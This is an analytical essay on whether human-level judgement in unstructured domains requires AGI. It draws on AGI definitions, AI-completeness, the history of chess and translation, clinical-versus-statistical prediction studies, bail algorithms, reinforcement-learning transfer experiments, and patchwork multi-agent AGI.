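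The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in September that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus also offered his own ten-point test and judged that Astra passed one or two points, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* in Business Today. In an earlier essay, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, he had objected to a similar claim in the journal *Nature*, arguing that high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, are different from flexibility in the real world.

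The consultancy Forrester took the other side in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. It agreed that Huang's statement looked more like marketing than measurement, but accused independent critics of moving the goalposts. Marcus had helped write the Hendrycks definition, which requires an AI to match a well-educated adult, yet Forrester thought several of his ten points required something closer to superintelligence. The complaint is reasonable, but showing that Astra meets the Hendrycks definition would still require a new set of scores.

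Live Science reported more specific doubts about Astra. The model scored 61 on an index of general reasoning from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as its predecessor and below rivals from Anthropic and Meta. It also fell in the firm's ranking for workplace tasks from 44 occupations. Two doctoral researchers at Stanford, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, criticised OpenAI for changing published figures after the launch, including a rate of false statements that went from 4.2% to 2.0% and back. An early draft of the announcement also gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, which the final version changed to 99.9%. ARC Prize's results include both scores, for different levels of effort, so OpenAI may only have changed which run it publicised.

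Aguilera Briones anticipated much of this dispute by testing a simplified claim against several families of definition. The claim was that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based on task performance supported it, and those let the person making the claim pick the tasks. DeepMind's levels, the Hendrycks score and Chollet's approach did not support it, and the economic definition gave no clear answer. The analysis used evidence from 2024 and 2025, and Astra has since changed the result for Chollet's approach, at least as measured by ARC-AGI-3. Most of the disagreement in September was about which definition to use, and Huang's claim could not be checked because he offered no definition.

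### Is human intelligence general?

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, think the term AGI should be dropped. They argue that human intelligence, which most definitions use as the model of generality, is not general. In their view, evolution made people good at what mattered for survival, such as walking, seeing and planning, and people mistake this range of abilities for generality because they can't perceive what lies outside it. They give the example of Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player in history but whom ordinary chess programs beat easily. They say he is good at chess only by human standards, because humans as a species are bad at it.

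Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have argued that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain is general in the way a computer is, because with enough time, memory and data it could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

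As a replacement, they propose superhuman adaptable intelligence, an AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do and can also do tasks that humans cannot. It would be measured by how fast it learns new tasks. They expect specialised systems to outperform general ones, because a system that spreads its resources over every task will do worse than one that concentrates on a few. To support this, they cite the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no learning method is best for every possible problem.

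That theorem has less force here than it appears to, because it concerns performance across all possible problems. Most of those have no pattern at all, while the problems people care about share a great deal of structure. What a model learns about contracts may well help it with staffing. It takes experiments to find out whether specialists or generalists do better at real work.

If people are specialists, as Goldfeder and colleagues argue, then the judgement people use to make decisions about hospital wards can't require generality in the strict sense those researchers use. It could still require roughly the breadth of a human mind, which is what most people mean when they claim that AGI is a precondition for such judgement.

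### Which definitions already include judgement

As with Roitblat's definition, listing judgement among many requirements for AGI doesn't make it true by definition that matching human judgement in unstructured domains requires AGI. Some definitions come closer to doing so than others.

| Definition | Place of open-ended judgement | What the precondition claim becomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Universal intelligence | None directly, since each environment supplies its own rewards | Unclear until someone sets a pass mark |
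| OpenAI's charter | Included, because much paid work consists of it | Close to true by definition if the judgement spans most occupations |
| DeepMind's levels | One possible task among many | No narrow system can reach Competent at judgement |
| DeepMind's ten faculties | Some ingredients, but no faculty of that name | Good judgement needs all ten faculties |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' score | Some ingredients, such as planning and understanding others' beliefs | False if AGI means 100% |
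| ARC Prize's "any skill a human can" acquire | Included as something to learn | Nothing can judge well unless it also learns every other skill efficiently |

The ten faculties are closer to judgement than their names suggest. The detailed version of the list includes setting goals, choosing between contradictory ones, and abduction, which Hunter and Bowen regard as the heart of command. Burnell and colleagues predict that a system weak in one faculty will have trouble with some real-world tasks, but they don't say which. They also don't claim that a machine needs every faculty on the list to judge well. If it did, the precondition claim would be a real discovery about minds.

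The charter comes closest to settling the question by definition, because the claim that matching human judgement in unstructured domains requires AGI is ambiguous. "Unstructured domains" can mean all of them together or any one of them. An AI that matched human judgement in all of them would have to be as good as the people who run hospitals, plan campaigns, bring up other people's children and draft constitutions. Almost any definition would count such a system as AGI, or very nearly, so the claim would be safe but uninformative. It is a much bolder claim that matching human judgement in a single unstructured domain requires AGI.

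The claim that matching human judgement in a single domain requires AGI looks weakest under the Hendrycks score. Ten of the score's hundred points are for hearing and ten are for speed, including how fast a system can draw circles with a mouse. An AI that could weigh up the future of a maternity ward but not repeat a rhythm would score below 100%, as would many hospital managers.

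## Which tasks need general intelligence

The claim that matching human judgement requires general intelligence is boldest when made about a single domain, because its defenders must then explain why one kind of decision should require all other human abilities. AI researchers call a task AI-complete if only a system that can do everything human intelligence can do could perform it. Yampolskiy's *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* credits the term to Fanya Montalvo in the 1980s and quotes its 1991 entry in the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang. The entry's examples were seeing and understanding a language as well as a person does. Nobody had managed either, because each seemed to need so much background knowledge and intelligence, even though it might look like a self-contained problem.

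### The analogy with NP-completeness

The term is modelled on "NP-complete", from the branch of mathematics that studies how much work a computer must do to solve a problem. Roughly, NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, even if finding one takes an extremely long time. Suppose a hospital has to fit 200 operations into four time slots, and no surgeon can do two at once. A computer can easily check a finished timetable, but there are about 10^120 ways to assign the operations to the slots.

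The scheduling problem can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for each operation and a line between any two that share a surgeon. A program that can colour the dots with four colours, so that no line joins two dots of the same colour, has also produced the timetable, even if its programmer never thought about surgeons. Mathematicians call this kind of translation a reduction. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP has a quick reduction to it, so a fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains that the discovery of NP-completeness connected thousands of seemingly unrelated problems from physics, biology, industry and logic.

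A task is AI-complete in the strong sense if a system that does it could be turned, by some routine conversion, into a system that does everything else people can do. Many people use the term in a weaker sense, to mean that a task draws on many different abilities. For example, consulting a town about its maternity ward takes reading, arithmetic, tact and a memory for what people said at the last meeting. A system doing this job needs those abilities, or substitutes for them, but it doesn't necessarily need every other human ability. The claim that matching human judgement in unstructured domains requires general intelligence depends on something close to the strong sense, but most of the arguments for it support only the weak one.

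The strong sense is meaningful only if the conversion is routine. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* makes the equivalent point about mathematics, that completeness is an empty notion unless the procedure that translates one problem into another is too weak to solve the problems itself. If brilliant engineers may do whatever they like during the conversion, they can "turn" a pocket calculator into a general intelligence without the calculator contributing anything.

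Nobody has given a convincing formal reduction from everything people can do to an ordinary job such as translating a novel or running a ward. Yampolskiy comes closest. He imagines a "Human Oracle" that can compute whatever any human mind can compute, and calls any problem the oracle can solve an AI problem. An AI problem is AI-complete if a quick procedure converts every other AI problem into it. His first example is the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Any other AI problem can be converted into the test by asking it as a question during the conversation and reading off the answer. Further reductions extend the result to answering questions and understanding speech.

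The conversion is routine, but the proof depends on an unusually demanding test. A machine passes an ordinary Turing test by replying as a person would. Most people asked to prove a theorem in number theory would say they have no idea, so a machine could say the same and pass without proving the theorem. The reduction works only if the test demands the best answer any human could give on any subject, and such a test includes every other task by definition.

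The same trick would make the maternity ward decision AI-complete. Someone could write into the brief that the ward should stay open if and only if a certain theorem is true, and a system that always decided such briefs correctly would need exceptional mathematical ability. But no hospital manager could decide them, so a system could match a manager's judgement without being able to decide them either. Yampolskiy rules out chess as AI-complete because a starting position can hold very little information. A manager's brief can hold anything, but the briefs managers actually receive cover a much smaller range.

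*Towards a theory of AI completeness* (Shahaf and Amir, 2007) offers a more practical approach, a model of computation that includes a human. As Yampolskiy describes it, the approach classifies problems by how the effort is split between human and machine. This gives a quantity instead of a yes-or-no answer. For the ward, it would be the amount of a manager's time still needed after software has done everything it can.

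### Chess, Go and mathematics

People have often used "AI-complete" informally to mean little more than "very hard at the moment". One attempted definition, which Yampolskiy attributes to Ahn and colleagues in 2003, is close to this usage: a problem is hard if no current program solves it and the AI community agrees that a solution would be difficult to find. That agreement has not been a good guide to which tasks need general intelligence.

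Chess is the clearest case of a task that seemed to require general intelligence but didn't. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent and would do other things besides play chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second, and it could do nothing else. Go has far too many possible moves for that kind of search, and its players often describe good positions in terms of shape and feel. Yet DeepMind's AlphaGo, which was just as narrow as Deep Blue, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one in 2016. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* lists these victories among the advances after which the field changed where it drew the line between machine and human.

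Defenders of the precondition claim can fairly answer that both games have fixed rules and a definite winner. Hofstadter's mistake is still instructive. He inferred that a machine would need general abilities such as analogy and planning because human players use them.

Research mathematics has no list of legal moves that anyone could search in practice, and a proof may depend on a new idea. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about transformations of infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (from the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that an internal model found the argument and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers. A week earlier, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the time needed to multiply two large n-by-n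 matrices grows as n^2.25. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*).

A task can therefore be extremely hard for people but within reach of current AI. Finding a proof is open-ended, but mathematics meets the first of Simon's criteria for a well-structured problem, because a machine could apply a definite test to any proposed solution. Unlike chess, the proofs don't show that a narrow system is enough, because Anthropic signed its paper with the name of Claude, a broad language model. They are good evidence that an AI can have original ideas when the question is fixed, but they don't show how well it would do if people disagreed about the question.

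### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel (1960) claimed in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* that no existing or imaginable program could work out what "pen" means when translating "The box was in the pen" in a story about a boy looking for his toy box. A pen can be something to write with or an enclosure for small children. Readers know at once that it means the enclosure here, because they know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are.

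Bar-Hillel argued that the surrounding words settle a word's meaning only for intelligent readers, who use their knowledge of the world. He was replying to the hope, common at the time, that a machine could settle the meaning by looking at enough of those words. A machine would need what he called a "universal encyclopedia", which he dismissed as fantasy. He thought that even a vast store of facts would fall short, because people can infer endlessly many more. For example, someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five and fewer than nine, without having memorised either fact.

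Bar-Hillel also warned against being impressed by partial success. By his estimate, a twenty-word Russian sentence has tens of thousands of possible renderings, because most of its words have more than one translation. A program that settles the translation of all but four words, and leaves three options for each of those, cuts the number to about eighty and seems nearly finished. Bar-Hillel expected the remaining 20% of the job to take many times the effort of the first 80%, and a few per cent to remain impossible to automate. He advised keeping a human editor and building tools to help.

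Machine translation had trouble with ambiguous words for decades, even after neural systems began learning from large collections of translated sentences. *Towards Effective Disambiguation for Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (2023) compared such systems with language models on a test of ambiguous words, translating from English into Spanish, Italian, German, Russian and Chinese. Showing a language model similar sentences, or training it further on ambiguous ones, raised its accuracy by up to 15 percentage points. *Translate With Care* (2025), which reviews this and related work, says language models have overtaken the dedicated systems and handle rare word senses and words with several meanings well, particularly in language pairs with plenty of data. It also found that models left out as much as 32% of the text in sentences that took reasoning to disambiguate, and that they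 still struggled with pronouns and gender.

The annual WMT conference on machine translation provides a broader test. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports on 60 systems that translated news articles, social media threads, stories and speech chosen to be difficult. Professional annotators marked the errors. The best system overall was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model from Google. The human translations reached the top group in only six of 15 language pairs. The systems still had trouble with non-standard language, specialist terms and, in some languages, gender agreement.

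Later results support the same conclusion, but the evidence is weaker. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranked general-purpose systems such as GPT 5.5 near the top and small open models near the bottom, but it used an AI judge and no human ratings. Automatic rankings can be badly wrong. In 2025, a system that came first in almost all of them did considerably worse with the human annotators. The tests are also getting harder. *North Small Translate* (2026) describes an earlier WMT benchmark as mostly "solved" by the best systems, but the 2026 one as significantly more difficult.

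Bar-Hillel was right that good translation takes encyclopaedic knowledge, but he was wrong that no machine could have it. Translation is the best historical evidence for the precondition claim, because broad systems did beat narrow ones at it. It supports only a weaker claim, though, because the language models that coped with ambiguous words in 2023 were broad without being AGI on most definitions. GPT-4, the best known of them, scored 27% on the AGI scale of Hendrycks and colleagues. Translation needed broad knowledge of the world, which these models had without most of the other abilities that make up general intelligence.

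Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, calls language an "AGI-complete" task, because learning to predict text gave models so much knowledge and reasoning that people can ask an open-ended range of things of them. That may describe well how these models became broad, but it doesn't establish that anything good with language must be broad. Musser points out that people who lose the ability to speak or understand words after brain damage may still do mathematics, play chess and compose music, so in the human brain, at least, language can be separated from these other abilities.

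### When simple formulas match experts

Machines did the tasks discussed so far badly for a long time. But psychologists have found many other tasks in which a formula simple enough to work out on paper does at least as well as professionals using their judgement.

The earliest comparison dates from 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 men paroled from Illinois prisons (Grove and Meehl, 1996, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*). To predict who would succeed on parole, he counted how many of 21 facts about each man, such as his age and previous offences, were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions, but left many cases undecided. They were slightly better than the count at identifying who would succeed and much worse at identifying who would fail.

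In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 studies of this sort in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He compared clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs the evidence, with statistical prediction, in which a formula or table combines it. The experts' predictions were not clearly better in any of the studies. In one, college counsellors predicted students' first-year grades from an eight-page form, several test results and an interview. A formula that used only an aptitude score and high-school grades did about as well for women and better for men.

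In another study, psychiatric staff predicted how 343 patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock treatment, and a scale made the same predictions by adding up ratings on 30 items. Combining the results that Grove and Meehl give for each group of patients yields about 81% correct for the scale and 45% for the staff. Many of the 30 ratings were psychiatrists' impressions, so the staff could evidently notice things that mattered, but the scale was better at putting them together.

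A later and much larger review, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), combined studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Grove and Meehl report that it covered 136 studies, on outcomes from medical diagnoses to bankruptcies, and treated a difference as meaningful if it was about as large as 60% correct against 50%. Formulas were more accurate in 64 studies, experts were more accurate in 8, and the two were roughly equal in 64. Experts had more information than the formula in most of the studies and never had less. Their training and experience made little difference, and they did relatively worse when they had interview data.

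The psychologist Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that the formulas can't have done better mainly because they had learned from the data how much weight to give each fact. In one of his examples, 80 students tried to predict the grades of 90 other students, all psychology graduate students at the University of Illinois, from ten measures, including test scores and ratings by classmates. Dawes compared their predictions with those of several linear models, which multiply each measure by a weight and add up the results.

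| Source of the predictions | Average correlation with real grades |
| --- | --- |
| Student judges | 0.33 |
| Linear models imitating each judge | 0.50 |
| Random weights, with plus and minus signs chosen correctly | 0.51 |
| Equal weights | 0.60 |

A correlation of 0 means that the predictions are useless, and 1 means that they line up perfectly with the grades. The second row is surprising because each model learned only to reproduce one judge's predictions, without access to the real grades, yet it predicted the grades better than the judge did. It did better because it applied the judge's own policy the same way every time. People get tired or are influenced by the last case, so they can give the same file a different answer on a different day.

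A rough calculation, which treats a judge's predictions as the model's predictions plus random noise, suggests how much this unsteadiness can reduce accuracy. The noise lowers the correlation with outcomes from 0.50 to 0.33, a factor of 0.66. Squaring that factor gives the share of the variance in the judge's predictions that comes from the steady policy, about 44%, and the other 56% is noise. The true share of noise is probably lower, since some of what the model leaves out may be insight, but any such insight did not make up for the noise. Equal weights do well for a related reason, which is that most sensible weightings rank people in nearly the same order when the measures tend to rise and fall together. Choosing the right measures therefore matters more than weighting them finely.

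These judges were students, so Dawes's example is weak evidence of how well a veteran admissions officer could do. The Grove review is better evidence on that point because its experts included highly trained specialists.

### Bail decisions in New York

At bail hearings, experienced judges make a high-stakes decision about whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. New York law required them to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to return to court, so the decision was mostly a prediction. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained an algorithm on each defendant's current charge, criminal record and age, but not race. The algorithm combined many small decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions, with later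 trees correcting the errors of earlier ones.

In a simulation of bail decisions, following an algorithm's risk predictions could have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without more missed dates. Judges had released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released then failed to appear in court.

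The simulation is subject to the selective labels problem, because a court learns whether a defendant would return only if a judge releases them. Judges may have jailed people for reasons missing from the records, such as their behaviour in the courtroom. If so, the jailed defendants were riskier than their records indicated, and an algorithm that released some of them would do worse than it did in the simulation.

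Kleinberg and colleagues compared an algorithm with judges without having to guess how jailed defendants would have behaved. Cases reach judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The researchers started with the people whom the most lenient judges had released, whose later behaviour was on record. The algorithm then chose which of these people to jail, until its jailing rate matched that of a stricter group of judges. It did better than the stricter judges. The method can't assess the release of defendants whom even the lenient judges jailed.

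The other main worry is that judges may care about more than whether defendants appear in court. Someone who stays in jail may lose a job, and a released defendant may hurt a neighbour. An algorithm that predicts missed court dates accounts for neither harm unless someone adds it. The researchers checked several such aims and found that the algorithm could lower every category of crime, including violent crime, while reducing racial disparities. But they chose which aims to check, so in the terms of Agrawal and colleagues, the algorithm made the predictions, while the law and the researchers set the value of each outcome.

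### The broken leg

Burgess's count and the bail algorithm are very narrow, yet they matched or beat people at tasks those people regarded as matters of judgement. So a professional's use of judgement on a task is poor evidence that the task needs it. But people had to define the question for all of these formulas, and the formulas needed a record of outcomes in earlier cases. That record doesn't always have to be huge. Grove and Meehl suggest that a clinic can check a borrowed formula by counting its hits and misses over a few hundred patients, which a trainee or a clerk could do.

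Meehl himself described the best-known limit of such formulas. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but his doctor mentions that he has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would drop the formula, which doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to show up in the data. This narrowness is a weakness because rare events are too varied to list in advance, and recognising one takes the same everyday knowledge a reader needs to work out which kind of pen the box was in.

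Experts who are allowed to overrule a formula when they spot a broken leg tend to do so too often. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) found that clinicians who were free to depart from a formula generally did worse than the formula alone, because their mistaken exceptions outnumbered the good ones. A broken leg is easy to verify and almost certain to keep someone at home, whereas an impression that someone seemed evasive in an interview is harder to verify and a less certain guide to what they will do. Making good exceptions therefore takes wide knowledge, but also the discipline to make them rarely, and experienced people often lack that discipline.

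### What a formula could do for the hospital

A formula could calculate the hospital's readmission score almost entirely on its own, because the question is fixed and the hospital has a record of many past outcomes. A nurse should be able to override the score for a patient whose only carer died that morning, and the hospital should track how often such overrides are right. Selective labels would become a problem once the hospital began acting on the scores. If high-risk patients get home visits and then stay well, they will look low-risk in the records.

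Formulas could also do part of the work on the maternity ward by forecasting the number of births, ambulance journey times in January and the chance of filling the night shifts. Some managers would probably object that their town is unique. Grove and Meehl answer this objection with the example of a prisoner who must play Russian roulette once and can choose between a revolver with one bullet and a revolver with five. It would be absurd to ignore the odds just because there will be only one shot. Likewise, what happened after other small wards closed is relevant to this one. They acknowledge that the real difficulty is deciding which group a case belongs to. The chance of a roadside birth might differ considerably between all small hospitals that closed a ward, those fifty minutes from the next ward, and those that kept a midwife on call, and the last group might contain only four hospitals.

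The managers could use Dawes's equal weights, which need no past cases. They might score each option for safety, travel, cost and staffing and add up the scores. That would stop them from changing their standard from one day to the next. Somebody would still have to choose the four criteria and think of the options. Nobody could test the result as Dawes tested his, because there is no later measurement, like the students' grades, to compare it with. The board will also see the consequences of only one option. If it closes the ward and every mother reaches the next hospital in time, the board still won't know how the midwife-led unit would have done.

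## Whether narrow systems can become general

Deep Blue could only play chess, and no improvement to it would have produced a translator. The pessimistic forecast about AI and judgement assumes that current methods have a similar limit. Even if matching people in unstructured domains takes a general system, current methods fail only if they can't produce one. Researchers have proposed several ways they might do so. A model could train on a single task so rich that it requires broad knowledge, or on many tasks at once. Developers could also join specialised systems together, or give a model tools and memory. Most real systems mix these approaches, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes.

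### Predicting text

People write about nearly everything they do, so knowledge of nearly any subject helps a language model predict text. For example, a model in training might reach this line in a hospital board's minutes: "The finance director opposed the midwife-led unit because of the". Thousands of nouns would be grammatical next, but to give "cost" or "insurance" a high probability, the model needs some knowledge of what finance directors worry about and what midwife-led units involve. Requests are text too, so a model that can continue any document can also attempt to answer any question.

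In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. They based this on what the models could do rather than on what text prediction requires. The models could discuss any topic that people had written about online, perform many kinds of task, and work in dozens of languages, and some could also handle images and sound. They could also learn a new task from the prompt alone, which is called in-context learning. For example, a user can define "equiantonyms" as opposites with the same number of letters and ask the model for examples, such as "love" and "hate".

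Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argue that in-context learning separates general systems from narrow ones. They consider a system trained on many tasks narrow if engineers chose all of the tasks in advance. They compare the models of 2023 to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but could run any kind of program. Agüera y Arcas also told Musser that a system's level of ability is separate from its generality. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

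If "AGI" means breadth at any level of skill, then present methods produced it years ago and the third premise of the pessimistic forecast is false. But the precondition claim also becomes much less interesting, because models met the precondition by 2023 and were still poor substitutes for a hospital manager. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig limited their claim to information tasks that people can do, that a user can put into words, and that have "quantifiable performance". Deciding the future of the maternity ward meets the first two conditions but not the third.

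Text prediction also has a weakness as preparation for judgement, because it rewards a model for writing what people would write, whether or not they were right. A model trained on minutes from a hundred boards would learn how boards argue, including how they talk themselves into bad decisions, but few of the minutes would record how the decisions turned out years later. Later training can correct some of this, but only if someone can supply a signal that distinguishes good decisions from bad ones.

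The argument from breadth has more recent supporters. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports on a commentary in *Nature* by two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist, who conclude that artificial systems are now generally intelligent "by reasonable standards". Marcus and two colleagues reply that the term originally required flexible competence that transfers to unfamiliar situations. Experimenters can at least measure whether competence transfers in this way.

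### Training on many tasks

Much of the recent progress in reasoning has come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check scores the model's output, for example by testing whether a sum is right or a program runs. Such checks exist for mathematics and code but not for most managers' decisions. The route to generality therefore depends on transfer, meaning that training on tasks that can be checked automatically must also improve the model at tasks that can't.

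The best evidence against transfer comes from *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which compared 18 models before and after reinforcement learning. On average, the models improved by about 2.9 percentage points on tests from the fields they were trained in but got worse by about 3.2 points on tests from other fields. One coding model gained 30 points in coding and lost 23 in other fields.

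Those 18 models differed in many ways besides their training data, so Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of one small model on 40,000 problems each. The first copy's problems were in mathematics, the second's in programming, and the third's in other subjects that depend on knowledge. Training in mathematics helped with programming and vice versa, but neither carried over to tests of law, finance and medicine. Training on the knowledge questions did carry over to mathematics and programming.

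Hu and colleagues call the reasoning needed for law, finance and medicine "unstructured" because it follows no fixed sequence of steps and may involve ambiguous or conflicting evidence. Yet their tests in these fields have an answer key and are much better structured than the decision about the ward. A failure to transfer even to these tests is therefore a bad sign for transfer to real management decisions.

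Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, reached a more hopeful result. They pointed out that earlier comparisons had changed both the practice problems and the scoring method at once. They varied these separately, each time training the same four-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts. The scorer was either a checker, which compared the final answer with a known one, or a reward model, which was a second network trained on people's preferences to grade the whole reply. The chat score in the table is how often an AI judge preferred the model's replies to a reference model's, corrected for length.

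| Practice material | Scorer | Mathematics | Programming | Open-ended chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics | Checker | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Questions from many subjects | Checker | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% |
| Questions from many subjects | Reward model | 78.6% | 78.0% | 47.8% |
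| Chat | Reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Training on mathematics with a checker raised the chat score from 4.3% to 29.9%, so some ability transferred. But the gains from training with a checker levelled off. General-Reasoner, a model of the same size trained with a checker on 46 times as many prompts, scored only 30.3%. Training on chat with a reward model produced a chat score twice as high, and it improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. A different AI judge gave much lower chat scores but ranked the models in the same order, with 21.9% for the chat-trained model and 8.9% for the one trained on mathematics with a checker.

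The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Yin and colleagues started from a model fresh from pretraining, which still had a lot to learn about answering people. Hu and colleagues started from models that could already follow instructions, so there was less room for easy improvement. This difference can't fully explain the disagreement, because Yin and colleagues also trained a copy to imitate 5,000 sample conversations, and its chat score fell to 2.6%. Both studies found that skills transfer more easily from loosely defined tasks to tightly defined ones than the reverse.

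This counts against the hope that enough training in mathematics and programming will eventually produce good judgement. It also suggests that models get better at open-ended tasks by practising them. In experiments by Yin and colleagues, the chat score rose from 34.8% with 1,000 chat prompts to 46.4% with 3,000 and 61.2% with 5,000, although the longer runs also had more training steps. Such practice needs a good scorer, which can be hard to find. Almost anyone can say which of two chat replies they prefer, so a reward model has plenty of human preferences to learn from. But far fewer people can say which of two plans for a maternity ward is better, and they often disagree.

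Writing has a similar problem. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) notes that models trained on open-ended writing without a reliable check tend to produce fluent but poor text, and tries to train a reward that recognises the work of expert writers. Both transfer studies used small models, and Yin and colleagues tested only single replies, so neither study establishes what would happen if a leading company trained a far larger model on long projects.

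### Joining specialists together

A general system might also consist of many narrow ones. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed that advanced AI could take the form of comprehensive AI services, a collection of systems that each do a limited job but together cover nearly everything people want done. In a 2018 talk at the EA Global conference, he said that "comprehensive" serves the same purpose as "general" in AGI. He avoided "AGI" because people take it to mean a single agent with goals of its own.

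Nobody could list every useful service in advance, so Drexler's collection includes the service of developing new ones. AI research consists of human tasks, so if AI can gradually automate human tasks, it can gradually automate AI research too. A hospital that needed a new system would describe it to one service, clarifying the request if necessary. Other services would generate designs, build and test the system, and then monitor and upgrade it. No single service would need to be good at everything, because the generality would come from the process of developing specialised services.

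Drexler also separates what a system knows from what it does. A translation service could draw on history, chemistry, psychology and engineering and still only translate. This weakens the argument that judgement needs AGI because it needs broad knowledge. A service that advises hospital boards might need to know about employment law, childbirth, winter roads and local politics, but it wouldn't need to compose music or control a robot.

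Drexler acknowledged a limit that especially affects unstructured domains. The automated research of 2019 searched design spaces that people had defined, and he expected defining new spaces to depend on human insight "for some time to come". In Simon's terms, people were still supplying the structure. A collection of services that couldn't supply structure itself would help a good manager but couldn't replace one.

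Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, call a similar idea the patchwork AGI hypothesis. They suggest that AGI may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is an AGI. In their example, a group of agents produces a financial report. Agent A takes the request and has agent B search for company filings and market news. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, agent D writes code to analyse trends, and agent A summarises the results. The group can produce the report even if no member could do so alone.

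Tomašev and colleagues think costs will push AI in this direction. The best model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough, and the number of specialist systems grows. Common standards for communication between agents then make these specialists easier to combine. General ability could build up slowly, or arrive suddenly when someone introduces a better coordinator. High setup costs for agents would delay it. Because there might be no clear moment of arrival, Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for networks that routinely solve problems no member could solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects.

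They compare such networks to research institutes, which take on problems too large for any one scholar. But the scholars and the director who divides up the work already have general intelligence. The comparison supports the idea that groups can do more than individuals, but not that narrow systems can combine into a general one.

In the financial example, most of the difficulty that matters for judgement falls on agent A. People have written thousands of financial reports, and anyone in the trade knows roughly what the parts are. The maternity ward decision is much harder to divide. One agent could forecast births and another could estimate the cost of night shifts, but the coordinator would have to notice that sharing a rota with the neighbouring hospital changes both the forecast and the cost, and decide how much a dangerous journey matters. A coordinator that can do all that already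 has most of the abilities of a good manager. Current agent networks usually use broad language models as coordinators, so their successes are weak evidence that narrow parts are enough.

People may also fill gaps in a network's abilities. Tomašev and colleagues would still call a network patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if it hired human experts for limited jobs but set its own objectives. A network that asked the hospital's managers what the objectives should be would not meet that condition, and it would also be leaving the judgement to people.

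### Tools and memory around a model

Some failures of language models seem to come from missing tools. For example, a model that forgets every conversation is bad at running a project. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compares testing a model without its usual tools to testing a literate person who isn't allowed to write. If this comparison is right, engineers could make a model general without further training by giving it a notebook, a calculator and a search engine.

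GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results are the clearest support for this route. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that the score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with a harness that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. The model already had the ability, but poor memory had lowered its score.

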